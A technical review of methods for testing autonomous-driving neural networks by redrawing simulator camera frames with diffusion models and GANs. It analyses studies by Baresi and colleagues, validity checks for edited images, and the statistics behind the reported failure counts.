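Some of these problems are easy to detect. de Curtò and colleagues ask a VLM the same question with the real image, with a blank one, with the real image again, and with a mirror image. If the answer stays the same when the image is blank, the model isn't using the picture. The repeat is necessary because some models contradict themselves. The useful quantity is

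share of answers that change on a blank image − share that change on a repeat

Kimi-K3's answers were effectively random in this set-up. Its first share was 0.77, which alone would suggest strong dependence on the image, but it also changed its answer on 79 percent of identical repeats, so the difference was −0.02.

Mirroring the road image tests whether a model distinguishes left from right. The two large models that responded to distance never swapped "left" and "right" when the image was mirrored. Warning a model against repetitive answers can make them more frequent. When the prompt told Qwen2.5-VL 72B not to repeat the same answer for every image, the share of its most common answer rose from 37 to 93 percent.

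Combining models worked better. de Curtò and colleagues used 16 frames to select two VLMs, then asked each whether a hazard was close in the original picture and in its mirror image, which gave four votes. On 272 other frames, counting two votes as a warning gave a balanced accuracy of 0.954. Giving no answer on ties raised accuracy to 0.973, and the system still answered 82 percent of the time. Requiring a unanimous vote raised it to 0.996, but the system answered only 65 percent of the time. These frames came from one simple simulator, so the numbers won't carry over to street photographs, but a tester can likewise use disagreement to decide which images a person should check.

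Similar checks would suit a VLM that describes pairs of images. It should report no change when shown the same image twice. If the order of a pair is reversed, it should report a change from red to blue as a change from blue to red. Mixing passing pairs with failing ones supplies the missing rate from the worked table and shows how often the VLM reports a change that isn't there.

False reports matter most for rare features. Suppose a new shadow falls across the lane in 5 percent of edited images, and the VLM reports it in 90 percent of those but also in 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 images, it correctly reports 45 shadows and falsely reports 95, so about two-thirds of its reports are wrong. A newly named feature like teal is therefore a candidate for the next round of edits, and someone should check a sample of its images before retraining the network.

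## Redrawing a simulator's camera images while the controller drives

An error on a single edited image rarely shows whether a car would have left the road. Baresi and colleagues therefore edited a simulator's camera images in closed loop, while the simulator still computed how the car moved.

### One step of the simulation

They built the method into the Udacity simulator, whose camera frames measure 320 by 160 pixels. Each step runs as follows:

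1. The simulator renders a camera frame and pauses.
2. A generator redraws the frame to show a different condition, such as a desert.
3. An automatic check compares the shape of the road in the two images. If a diffusion model has changed it too much, the model draws the frame again.
4. The steering network receives the redrawn frame and returns a command.
5. The simulator applies the command to the car in the original scene, computes its new position and continues.

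Because of the pause, a slow generator only adds computing time. Without the pause, a car travelling at 30 km/h would cover 18 metres while the slowest generator drew one image.

The simulator records a failure when the car leaves its lane or hits something. It detects both from the car's position in the original scene, not from the redrawn image. The car can therefore still hit a tree that the generator has painted over, but can't hit a boulder that the generator has added to the verge. This matters little for lane keeping, because the car usually has to leave the road before it reaches either object.

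Baresi and colleagues kept the simulator's physics because systems that generate the whole drive learn the physics from recordings, which contain few or no crashes.

### Three ways to redraw the frame

They compared three strategies, built from the generators described earlier. All used 30 denoising steps.

| Strategy | Model | What holds the road in place | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | InstructPix2Pix | The input image | Image scale 2, text scale 10 |
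| Inpainting | Stable Diffusion | The simulator's exact road mask | Text scale 10 |
| Inpainting with refinement | Stable Diffusion, then ControlNet | The mask, then an edge map | Text scale 10, 50 percent noise in the second pass |

Because inpainting alone leaves the road surface untouched, the strategies test different things even when the prompt names the same condition.

### From 52 conditions to nine

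The six categories of conditions are weather, seasons, times of day, landscapes, cities and countries. Baresi and colleagues count 52 conditions but list 51. They left out rain and snow because a slippery road may require different steering, in which case the original road's shape no longer determines the right command. They kept "winter", although a generator may well cover the road in snow when given that prompt.

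*GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) objects that some testers use diffusion models only to replace elements, such as the background, that should not affect the output. These testers don't have to work out a new correct answer, but they give up much of what the models can generate. In the Udacity tests, for example, no prompt produces a new junction or a sharper bend.

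Testing all 52 conditions would have taken too long, so the team picked nine according to their distance from the training data. They measured distance with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. They trained it on the steering networks' training images, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. For each condition and strategy they generated 2,000 images, measured the rebuilding error, and sorted the conditions into three groups. They then chose three conditions per group from those that landed in the same group under all three strategies:

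- near the training data: sunny, summer, afternoon
- in between: autumn, desert, winter
- far from the training data: dust storm, forest, night

The groups rank conditions within each strategy, but the distances themselves vary widely between strategies. For instruction editing, the average error rose from 0.074 in the near group to 0.218 in the far group. For inpainting, it rose only from 0.067 to 0.078, and with refinement from 0.070 to 0.082. By this measure, inpainted images from the far group are about as familiar as instruction-edited images from the near group. The difficulty of a condition such as "dust storm" therefore depends on the strategy, and a higher failure count for instruction editing may partly reflect the larger change to the images.

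### Flicker and waiting time

A diffusion model generates each frame from fresh noise, so a tree beside the road can become a house a fraction of a second later. Reusing the same noise would only partly help, because the noise stays fixed in the image while the scenery moves across it. *DecoupleGS* (2026) attributes both the delay and the inconsistency to such models working on flat images, without an underlying three-dimensional scene.

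Flicker can hide failures as well as cause them, because unrelated steering errors partly cancel. The average of 20 independent errors is typically about 4.5 times smaller than a single one. In a real dust storm, the same misleading cue may last for minutes and keep making the car steer to one side.

The next table shows the computational overhead of redrawing the images. In the Udacity runs, DAVE-2 drove for 2,000 steps. In CARLA, a more detailed city simulator, the generator redrew three larger camera views at every step.

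| Method | One image, Udacity (ms) | Run, Udacity (min) | Three views, CARLA (ms) | Run, CARLA (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No redrawing | – | 15.7 | – | 16.6 |
| Instruction editing | 895 | 76.9 | 3,378 | 150.7 |
| Inpainting | 1,245 | 53.2 | 8,442 | 358.5 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 2,173 | 74.1 | 11,351 | 474.5 |
| Distilled CycleGAN | 12 | 16.0 | 82 | 19.9 |

Instruction editing is the fastest diffusion method per image, but its Udacity run took the longest. The road check rejected 48 percent of its images, so each accepted frame took an average of 1 / (1 − 0.48) = 1.9 attempts, or 1.7 seconds. Over 2,000 steps this adds 57 minutes, which roughly explains the measured time. The same calculation for inpainting with refinement gives 98 minutes, but the measured time was 74.

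### Training a fast translator

Baresi and colleagues solved both problems with knowledge distillation, which trains a small, fast model (the student) to imitate a large, slow one (the teacher). Their student was CycleGAN, a GAN that translates images from one set into the style of another.

CycleGAN trains two translators together. T turns a simulator image o into an edited one, and R turns an edited image õ back. Two further networks try to tell translated images from genuine members of each set, which pushes T towards the look of the diffusion model's output. As in DeepRoad, a further term penalises any loss on the round trip:

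‖R(T(o)) − o‖ + ‖T(R(õ)) − õ‖

This encourages T to keep the road where it was but does not guarantee it, because T can also pass information to R in faint patterns that a person would overlook.

The team trained a separate CycleGAN for each of the nine conditions under each of the three strategies, 27 students in all. Each learned from 2,000 simulator images and their edited versions over ten passes. During a test, only T runs, taking 12 milliseconds per image. It has no noise input, so the same frame always gives the same result, and similar frames tend to give similar results.

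Running time rose by less than 2 percent partly because the test setup was already slow. Even without redrawing, a step took 471 milliseconds, nearly all of it for communication, logging and other overhead. DAVE-2 itself took only 1.2 milliseconds. In a simulator running at 20 frames per second, 12 milliseconds would take up a quarter of the time available for each frame.

Training the study's 36 students, presumably 27 for Udacity and nine for CARLA, also took more than 150 hours of GPU time, or about four hours each. A student saves 58 minutes per run compared with inpainting and refinement, so it takes more than four runs to make up for its training time. In the main experiment, each student served four runs, one for each steering network, so speed alone would hardly have justified training them. The saving grows with each additional controller that drives on the same images.

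Newer generators reduce the need for a student by taking fewer denoising steps. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a closed loop between the simulator MetaDrive and a version of Stable Diffusion that needs only a few steps, while comparable driving generators take 50 to 100. The loop tests two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, at two frames per second. At 30 km/h a car moves 4.2 metres between frames, which may be enough for a planner but is coarse for lane keeping. The renderer *DriveRender* (2026) takes one to four steps. In its examples, lane markings stay continuous on drives of up to 20 seconds, and one-step and four-step images look very similar even when the camera moves three metres sideways.

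### What the translator may lose

All 600 failures that Baresi and colleagues report for Udacity came from runs in which CycleGAN generated the images. They give no failure counts for runs on the diffusion models' own images, so the results include the effect of any difference between CycleGAN and the diffusion models it was trained to imitate.

The most obvious loss with inpainting is the mask. The teacher copies the road pixels from the original frame, but the student redraws the whole image and has only learned that the road usually looks unchanged. The road check still runs on the student's images, but retrying after a rejection is pointless because the student would draw the same image again.

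The student's images are also less varied. A diffusion model can draw thousands of different autumns, some with bare trees and some with leaves on the road, but the student turns a given frame into autumn in only one way and at one strength. When Lambertenghi and colleagues drove the real Passat with filtered images, some failures occurred below the strongest settings, so a test with a single version of each condition can miss failures.

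A student can also copy its teacher's mistakes. *HyPER-GAN* (2026), on making video-game images more realistic, warns that a translator used to produce training pairs may pass on its artefacts. Pairs still helped in *REGEN* (Pasios and Nikolaidis, 2025), a similar two-stage system for the game Grand Theft Auto V. A slow translator produced realistic versions of game frames, and a fast network trained on the matched pairs gave better results than one trained without pairs. Baresi and colleagues also knew which edited image belonged to which original, but CycleGAN in its standard form ignores that information.

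They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, to choose the best version of each student. This score would hardly change if the student moved some bends slightly to the left and others to the right.

Even a close match between individual images may not be enough. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) describes an attempt to imitate CARLA's fog with a standard formula. For a pixel that shows something at distance r,

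õ = o · e^(−βr) + A · (1 − e^(−βr))

where β is the density of the fog and A its brightness. The formula accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the road area of CARLA's own fog images. The steering network nevertheless reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's, and the researchers dropped it. Applied to distillation, this suggests comparing the controller's commands on the student's and the teacher's versions of the same frames. If they differ by more than the commands on two of the teacher's own versions do, the student has added something.

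### The 600 failures

In the main experiment, four steering networks each drove under nine conditions, each drawn in three ways, for a total of 108 runs. The networks were DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch (both from a public Udacity competition), and one based on a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. Each run lasted 2,000 steps and could include many failures. The table adds up lane departures and collisions for all four networks.

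| Strategy | Near training data | In between | Far from training data | Total | Failures per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 | 11.4 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 | 2.7 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 | 2.6 |
| All | 69 | 168 | 363 | 600 | 5.6 |

Instruction editing accounts for more than two-thirds of the failures, and three of its conditions (dust storm, forest and night) account for 42 percent of the total. Baresi and colleagues suggest that instruction editing caused more failures because it took the images further from the training data. They also note that people in their survey found these images the least realistic, so some may have misled the networks for reasons unrelated to the weather.

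The 600 failures reflect fewer than 600 separate weaknesses. The track has 40 sectors, and under the three far conditions with instruction editing, Epoch failed 80 times in 35 of them. That averages more than two failures per affected sector over three runs, so Epoch must have failed in many sectors under more than one condition.

The mix of failures also differed between the networks. Of DAVE-2's 123 failures, 107 came from instruction editing and only 12 from inpainting, so new scenery alone seldom made it fail. The Vision Transformer's 128 failures were spread more evenly, with 49 from instruction editing, 33 from inpainting and 46 with refinement. This would fit a network that uses the whole image and not mainly the road.

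Its steering also became jerkier as the images grew less familiar, up to 3.4 times its normal level, while the other three mostly steered more smoothly than usual. Baresi and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks respond more steadily because they concentrate on local features. But a controller can steer smoothly and still fail. Epoch's jerkiness fell to 0.41 times its normal level in the same three runs that produced its 80 failures. A network that no longer recognises the road may hold the wheel still, which keeps the steering smooth but fails at the next bend.

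Retraining the networks on a mixture of original and edited images reduced their failures in the simulator's own conditions by an average of 35 percent.

### Whether "20 times more" is a fair comparison

Baresi and colleagues say that their method found 20 times more failures than the simulator's built-in conditions, which produced 31: 7 for DAVE-2, 11 for Chauffeur, 5 for Epoch and 8 for the Vision Transformer. The ratio of 600 to 31 is 19.4, but it compares total failures rather than failures per run, and they don't state how many runs produced the 31.

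The number was probably much smaller than 108. The paper describes the simulator's own conditions as different times of day plus rain, snow and fog. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), which describes how these conditions were added to the simulator, gives the same short list. If each network drove once in each of b conditions, there were 4b baseline runs. The next table shows how the comparison changes with b.

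| Built-in conditions (b) | Baseline runs | Baseline failures per run | Edited failures per run, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1.9 | 2.9 times |
| 8 | 32 | 1.0 | 5.7 times |
| 27 | 108 | 0.3 | 19.4 times |

The factor of 20 would hold per run only if the simulator had 27 conditions. If it had four, which is closer to the description, edited runs failed about three times as often as runs in those conditions. Instruction editing would then produce 5.9 times as many failures per run as the simulator's weather, but inpainting and refinement only 1.4 and 1.3 times as many. Edits near the training data would produce 1.9 failures per run, almost the same as the simulator's weather, which agrees with the team's finding that these mild edits caused no more failures than the built-in conditions.

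The baseline's difficulty also depends on its settings. The simulator's rain can range from 100 to 10,000 particles per second, and a tester who raises the rate will presumably find more failures. In a later experiment, reported in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025), a version of DAVE-2 completed 64 percent of a set of Udacity roads in normal weather and 14 percent in the simulator's fog.

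The locations of the failures are better evidence that the edits expose new problems. With the built-in conditions, no network failed in more than 17.5 percent of the track's sectors. With instruction editing far from the training data, the figure was between 45 and 87.5 percent, and some of the new failures happened in sectors where no network had failed under any built-in condition. Prompts also make conditions easy to add, which a failure rate per run doesn't measure. To add one, a tester only has to write a prompt and train another student.

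### A city drive with three cameras

A smaller experiment in CARLA tested InterFuser, a driving system that combines three camera views with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. InterFuser had to follow ten routes through a simulated town with traffic, pedestrians and signals. Baresi and colleagues used inpainting as the teacher and protected road users, signs and signals as well as the road. A single student redrew all three views, so that a building seen by two cameras would look roughly the same in both. The LiDAR data stayed unchanged, although a real dust storm would disturb the laser too.

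InterFuser committed no violations with the original camera images, but with edited images it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. The average share of the route it completed also fell from 84 to 78 percent, though traffic jams make this drop unreliable, since they stopped even some unedited runs after 13 percent of the route.

The number of runs also matters. If each of the nine conditions was run once on each of the ten routes, there were 90 edited runs and perhaps ten unedited ones. If editing had no effect and red-light violations occurred at the same rate throughout, ten runs would produce 2.8 violations on average, and none about 6 percent of the time. Under the same assumptions, ten runs would produce 0.3 collisions on average, and none about 72 percent of the time. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the edits cause InterFuser to run red lights, but hardly any that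 they cause collisions.

Performance at signals suffered more, probably because LiDAR can still detect a car ahead when the camera image is strange, but it can't tell red from green. The student might also have changed the signals themselves. Unlike its teacher, it redraws every pixel, and the automatic check only tests whether an area still counts as a traffic light, not which lamp is lit. Someone would have to look at the 25 cases to find out whether the light was still visibly red.

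### Simple filters in the same loop

A tester can also alter the frames without a generative model. Lambertenghi and colleagues ran DAVE-2 in Udacity and in Donkey Car, a simulator of a small radio-controlled car, while simple filters changed each camera image. They set a limit of 33 milliseconds per frame, and most filters took less than 10. They increased each effect until a person could no longer make out the scene, then divided the range below that point into five strength levels. They ran each filter at every level on ten roads, for a total of 50 runs per filter in each simulator.

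DAVE-2 completed every road on unfiltered images. Across all filters and strengths, it failed in an average of 26 percent of runs in Udacity and 15 percent in Donkey Car. The snow filter caused 35 failures in 50 runs in Udacity but two in Donkey Car, while higher contrast caused five in Udacity and 24 in Donkey Car. Both simulators used the same filters, road layouts and network design, but each rendered its own images and had its own trained copy of the network, so the dangerous filters in one are a poor guide to those in the other.

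These figures don't show whether diffusion edits find more failures than filters do. The benchmark excluded generative methods. It left out CycleGAN because a CycleGAN works only on images like its training images, and artistic style transfer because the results looked unrealistic. The two experiments also used different roads and counted failures differently.

In *PerturbationDrive*, Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026) turned the filters into a testing tool that now includes CycleGAN and style transfer. They list the diffusion edits of Baresi and colleagues as a future addition. The natural next step would be to test the filters and the diffusion edits in one loop, on the same roads.

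For some weather, filters also avoid flicker without training. Leonhard and colleagues overlay a green-screen video of rain, snow or smoke on the camera stream and synchronize the two, so that a snowflake continues to fall from one frame to the next. They also simulate drops that land on the lens and slide down it. The overlay can cover the road but never changes its shape. However, it can't turn the hills into a desert or change the light on the trees, which a diffusion model can do with a short prompt.

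The tool can also search for bad combinations of filter and road. It ranks the filters by how much they disturbed DAVE-2 in 2,450 earlier runs, and an evolutionary algorithm then varies the filter, its strength, and the number and sharpness of the bends. Diffusion prompts such as "dusk", "smoke" and "Tokyo" don't lie on a scale, so a tester who wanted to search over them would first have to measure their effects in the same way.

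### Combining several simulators

The differing results in Udacity and Donkey Car suggest running each test in more than one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes a search that does this for lane-keeping networks and looks for failures that don't depend on the simulator. On average, 70 percent of the failures it found met this criterion, compared with 47 percent for a search in a single simulator.

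The camera images alone can determine whether a controller fails. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a 450-metre street in Munich in CARLA and had DAVE-2 drive it at 20 km/h. With CARLA's own images, the car failed in all three runs, after 20 to 23 percent of the route.

The team then replaced the images with ones from Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as coloured, semi-transparent blobs fitted to real photographs. The road, physics and network stayed the same, and the car completed all three runs, as it had on the real street. But it spent 67 percent of the time outside the corridor it had kept to in reality, by half a metre on average.

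If a simulator's unedited images can cause failures, some failures on edited images may come from the simulator rather than the edit. Gaussian splatting avoids this problem and doesn't flicker, but it reproduces the weather from the day the street was filmed.

Because detailed simulators are slow, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) tried in *SimFusion* to use them only where they matter. They first ran 592 scenarios in both a detailed simulator and a simple one, which skips the sensors and gives the driving software exact positions. The outcomes matched in 78.5 percent of scenarios for the driving system Autoware Mini and 62.3 percent for the motion planner FrenetiX. Most of the matching outcomes were passes. When the outcomes differed, the simple simulator had usually missed a failure.

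A classifier learned from these pairs to predict whether the simulators would agree on a new scenario. If the classifier's confidence was above 0.8, the scenario ran in the simple simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one. In the same time, this method found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, all confirmed in the detailed simulator.

A control experiment by Sorokin and colleagues suggests that the learned predictions contributed less to the gain than they claim. For FrenetiX, choosing the simulator with the classifier found 22 percent more failures than choosing it at random. The classifier averaged 44 failures per search, so random choice must have found about 36, and the detailed simulator alone found 16. Most of the improvement therefore came from mixing the two simulators. The simple simulator also missed some failures. When the team reran a sample of scenarios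 that had been run only in the simple simulator and had passed, 20 percent failed in the detailed one for Autoware's emergency braking, and 16 percent for FrenetiX.

A simulator without camera images cannot be used to test a lane-keeping network, but the same idea could be applied to the two image generators that Baresi and colleagues used, the faster CycleGAN student and the slower diffusion model. A classifier would learn from paired runs to predict when the two generators lead to the same outcome. With inpainting and refinement, 100 such pairs would take about 150 hours of simulation, so this would be worthwhile only for a long series of tests.

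## Checking that the edited image still calls for the same action

An edit can change the road as well as the weather. In an example from Baresi and colleagues, a simulator's camera shows a straight road, and the diffusion model redraws it with a bend to the left. A lane-keeping network that follows the redrawn road steers left, which is correct for the image it received. An open-loop test still records a failure because the command doesn't match the one for the original image, and a closed-loop test records one because the car drives off the straight road that the simulator still uses.

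An edited image is semantically valid if it still shows everything that determines the correct output or action. For a steering network, this means u\*(õ) = u\*(o), where u\* is the action a careful driver would choose from the image. A program that could compute u\* reliably would be a better controller than the one under test, so testers check something easier. Three of the checks in the table come from tools described above. The fourth is part of RoboART, a tool built at Google DeepMind for testing robot arms on edited photographs (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, *Predictive Red Teaming*, 2025).

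| Check | What it compares | Counts an edit as valid if |
|---|---|---|
| Road overlap (Baresi and colleagues) | The road area in the original and edited images | The score is at least 0.9 |
| CLIP directional similarity (Prabhu and colleagues) | The change in the image and the change in its caption | The score is above 0.2 |
| VLM critic (Majumdar and colleagues) | The original image and four edited versions | The model picks that version as the best |
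| Precondition classifier (*SeFaR*) | The edited image and the written requirement | The classifier finds that the precondition holds |

### Overlap of the road area

The road check uses a score called OC-TSS, short for "one class, targeted semantic segmentation". A segmentation network marks the road in both images, and the score measures, from 0 to 1, how well the two areas agree.

Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, developed OC-TSS for a different purpose. They used GANs to make simulator images look real and wanted a measure of image quality that would predict DAVE-2's steering error. Across six sets of translated images, OC-TSS had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.44 with that error, so it accounted for 10 to 19 percent of the variation. The plain squared difference between pixels did equally well on images from one GAN,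 CycleGAN, but its correlations were only 0.07 to 0.12 on images from the other, pix2pix. OC-TSS is therefore more dependable than most measures, but it only weakly predicts what the controller will do.

To set the threshold, Baresi and colleagues sorted 150 simulator images by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns. They compared scores within and between these groups, inspected a sample of the results, and chose 0.9. They prioritized excluding images with the wrong road, even if that meant losing some good ones.

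An edited image can score above 0.9 even if the road now bends in the distance. On flat ground, a straight road forms roughly a triangle in the image, with its tip at the horizon. The top fifth of the triangle's height holds only 1/25, or 4 percent, of its area. If the generator bends this part completely out of its old position, and the score is the shared area divided by the combined area, the result is 0.96 / 1.04 = 0.92, and the image passes. If the nearest visible road is 4 metres ahead of the camera, the altered part starts 20 metres ahead, which a car at 30 km/h reaches in 2.4 seconds. A network that uses that part of the image may already start to turn.

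The check also ignores lane markings, because its segmentation network distinguishes only road from background. If the generator erases the centre line or adds a second one, the score can stay at 1. For a network that steers by the lines, such a change may affect the correct action more than a slightly wider road would.

For the city tests in CARLA, the team applied the same threshold separately to pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights. An overlap score is much stricter for small objects. Shifting a 200-pixel-wide stretch of road by one pixel gives a score of 199 / 201 = 0.99, but the same shift for a 10-pixel-wide traffic light gives 9 / 11 = 0.82, which fails the threshold.

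### Agreement between the picture and its caption

CLIP directional similarity needs no segmentation network. CLIP converts images and texts into vectors in one shared space, using an image encoder E_I and a text encoder E_T. If an edit changes the caption from p to p\*, the image should move in the same direction as the text. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two movements:

φ = [E_I(õ) − E_I(o)] · [E_T(p\*) − E_T(p)] / (‖E_I(õ) − E_I(o)‖ · ‖E_T(p\*) − E_T(p)‖)

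A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Prabhu and colleagues give the formula as one minus this cosine, but their algorithm keeps images with high scores, which makes sense only if the score is the cosine itself. Their threshold of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees. This is lenient, although two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually much closer to 90 degrees. They also require a similarity of at least 0.7 between the two images and at least 0.2 between image and text, and the edited image must match the new caption better than the old one.

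These scores describe the whole picture, so they are poor at detecting a shifted kerb. Suppose a snow edit moves the image's vector by 0.30 in the direction of the caption change, and an unintended bend in the road moves it by 0.05 at right angles to that direction. The score falls only from 1 to 0.30 / √(0.30² + 0.05²) = 0.99. The same bend would affect the score even less if the intended change were larger.

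In the survey of LANCE's images described above, people found the original label plausible for 99 percent of adjective edits and 93 percent of background edits. Each figure covers only ten images. Background edits include new weather and surroundings, the changes driving testers want most.

### A vision-language model as critic

VLMs can answer questions about a specific part of a picture. *EditEval*, a benchmark for image editing, found that scores from VLMs correlated with human ratings at about 0.72 to 0.94, much higher than CLIP-based scores did. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) cites these figures but warns that they may not carry over to its own task of judging the realism of added weather.

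In RoboART, the editor produces four versions of each camera image. Gemini 1.5 Pro receives the original, the four versions and an editing instruction. It gives its reasoning, then either picks the best version or answers that none is accurate, in which case RoboART drops the image. There is no numerical threshold, so the wording of the question determines how strict Gemini is. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemini rejected many acceptable edits when they gave it the editor's full instruction, so they gave it a shorter one.

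The full instruction told the editor to change the colour of the mat and preserve the objects on it, but the shorter one mentions only the colour. An edit that turns the mat blue and also moves a toy by three centimetres follows the shorter instruction, but it changes the correct grasp. The omission matters less for RoboART, which doesn't compare the robot's actions before and after the edit. A tester who expects the same grasp would have to ask about the objects' positions as well.

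Generating four versions helps only if the critic can distinguish valid versions from invalid ones. If each version has a 50 percent chance of being valid, independently of the others, a batch contains at least one valid version 94 percent of the time. But a critic that chooses at random still picks a valid version only half the time.

*EditInspector* (Yosef, Yanuka et al., 2025) measured how well VLMs inspect edits. Three people reviewed each of 783 edited photographs. By majority vote, 85 percent of the edits followed the instruction, but only 8 percent did so without an unexpected result, and 38 percent contained significant visual errors. Gemini 1.5 scored 70.3 percent when asked whether an edit was accurate and 58.5 percent when asked whether it contained such errors; guessing would score about 50. For 24 percent of the edits, it reported no difference between the original and edited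 pictures. On average, people listed six differences per edit and Gemini listed one. Newer models probably do better, but a VLM that overlooks most side effects can't confirm that the road or the objects stayed in place.

Irrelevant information in the question can also sway a critic. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested five models that chose between two edits. All five agreed less with human judges when the question included a made-up claim that most people preferred the edit the judges had rejected. A tester should therefore not tell the critic which version another check preferred.

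A VLM is safer to use for narrow questions about a small part of the image. *HorizonWeaver* (2026), an editor for driving scenes, crops each edited vehicle and uses a VLM to identify which way it faces. After removing an object, it uses the VLM to check whether the object is still visible, then compares edge maps of the area before and after the edit. It keeps the image only if both checks pass, so an edit that removes a car but distorts the kerb beside it can still be rejected.

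### Classifiers for the precondition

*SeFaR* uses image classifiers, or a VLM for the Mars tests, to check whether edited images still meet the precondition of a written requirement. These checks measure image quality after the fact and don't discard any images.

| Tests | Accuracy of the classifiers (%) | Edited images that met the precondition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 94.5 | 91.3 |
| Campus rover | 96.7 | 95.5 |
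| Mars | Not applicable (VLM) | 99.7 |
| All | – | 93.4 |

The green-light rule had the lowest rates, at 84.3 percent when the editor changed the whole background, 80.5 percent when it changed natural features, and 71.4 percent when it changed the density of the trees. *SeFaR* inspected samples of these images, found the road and surrounding objects unchanged, and concluded that the classifiers had underestimated the rates.

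This explanation is plausible for the first figure. The rule combines several conditions, each with its own classifier. If three classifiers each wrongly reject 5.5 percent of valid images, independently, only 0.945³ = 84.4 percent of valid images pass all three. It would take six such classifiers to lower the pass rate to 71.4 percent. Denser trees could also hide the traffic light, which was hard to see even in some of the originals. If nobody can see a green light in the picture, not accelerating may be sensible.

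The Mars figure is hard to interpret for a different reason. The VLM had to say whether the image contained big rocks, and a model that always answered yes would have scored 100 percent. Asking the same question about photographs without big rocks would show how reliable its answers are.

Even a perfect classifier would miss changes that the requirement doesn't name, such as the slight bend to the left discussed earlier.

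### What people made of the accepted and rejected images

Baresi and colleagues tested their road check against human judgement. For each of their three editing strategies, they selected 18 image pairs that the check had accepted and 18 that it had rejected, 108 in all. Participants saw the original and edited images side by side and said whether the road had the same shape and turned the same way. The team counted a pair as settled if at least two-thirds of the participants agreed, as they did for 87 pairs. The table's counts of unsettled pairs are calculated from the 54 pairs in each row.

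| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road | Unsettled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the image | 48 | 3 | 3 | 54 |
| Check rejected the image | 16 | 20 | 18 | 54 |

The paper reports that the check wrongly accepted only 3 percent of images, but this is 3 of all 87 settled pairs, including those the check rejected. Testers care about the error rate among accepted images, because only those reach the controller. Of the 51 settled pairs that the check accepted, 3 showed a different road, or 6 percent. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and 16 percent. Likewise, the reported 18 percent for wrongly rejected images is 16 of all 87 pairs, but 44 percent of the 36 that the check rejected.

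The unsettled pairs widen the range further. If all three unsettled images that the check accepted were invalid, the error rate would be 6 out of 54, or 11 percent. The share of rejected images with an unchanged road could be anywhere from 30 to 63 percent. People disagreed on a third of the rejected pairs but only 6 percent of the accepted ones, so many rejected images were probably borderline.

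Because the team chose equal numbers of accepted and rejected images, the table doesn't show how often each generator preserves the road. In actual use, the rejection rates were about 48 percent for instruction editing, under 1 percent for inpainting and 12 percent with refinement. The table also combines the three strategies. If all three wrongly accepted images came from instruction editing, at least 3 of its 18 accepted images (17 percent) were invalid. That would matter a lot because instruction editing caused more than two-thirds of the failures in the driving experiment.

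In a second survey, participants rated the realism of 90 images from 1 (not realistic) to 5 (very realistic). The set had 18 images from each of the three editing strategies, 18 from the simulator and 18 real photographs. Inpainting with refinement scored highest of the three strategies, slightly ahead of plain inpainting, and both scored clearly higher than instruction editing. All the edited images had passed the road check, so an image can preserve the road and still look artificial. A realistic image can also fail the check, for example if it shows a bend where the original road was straight.

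### How a strict threshold can hide failures

Rejecting a valid image takes extra time, because another must be drawn, and can also make the test easier. The segmentation network and the driving network both have to find the road, and a dust storm that hides it from one will probably make it hard for the other to find. In closed-loop testing, the diffusion model redraws each rejected frame, so the controller is more likely to receive versions of the storm in which the road is easy to find.

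To estimate roughly how large this effect is, we can consider 1,000 instruction-edited images, of which the check rejects 480, and apply the error rates from the survey. Among images with an unchanged road, we assume that the controller really fails on 10 percent of those accepted and 25 percent of those rejected, because the rejected ones are harder. These two failure rates are invented. We also assume that every image with a changed road produces a false alarm.

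| | Images | Real failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, same road | 489 | 49 | 0 |
| Accepted, different road | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Rejected, same road | 213 | 53 | 0 |
| Rejected, different road | 267 | 0 | 267 |

The check removes 267 of the 298 false alarms, but it also removes 53 of the 102 real failures. Although only 6 percent of the accepted images are invalid, they account for 31 of the 80 remaining apparent failures, or 39 percent. A stricter threshold would reduce that share but lose more real failures. Under these assumptions, one in six apparent failures among the rejected images is real, so it would be worth having a person check a sample of them before throwing them away.

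A controller can also give the right answer on an accepted image for the wrong reason. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) examined which evidence in an image determined a network's output, across 2,880 combinations of a generated image and a network. In 426 of them, the image ranked as close to its target and the output stayed consistent, but the network relied on noticeably different evidence. Of these, 163 concerned steering. The images came from only three simulated scenes, and the count depends on the cutoff used in the ranking. Still, a network might steer correctly on a generated image because of a cue that the real road lacks, and none of the four checks would detect this.

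### When the road stays the same but the right action changes

Snow can leave the road's shape untouched and still call for different driving. The highest speed at which a car can take a flat bend is

v = √(μ · g · r)

where μ is the friction between tyres and road, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r is the radius of the bend. For a radius of 30 metres, friction of 0.7 on a dry road allows 52 km/h, while friction of 0.2 on snow allows 28 km/h. A car travelling at 30 km/h can take the dry bend easily, but on snow it will slide at any steering angle.

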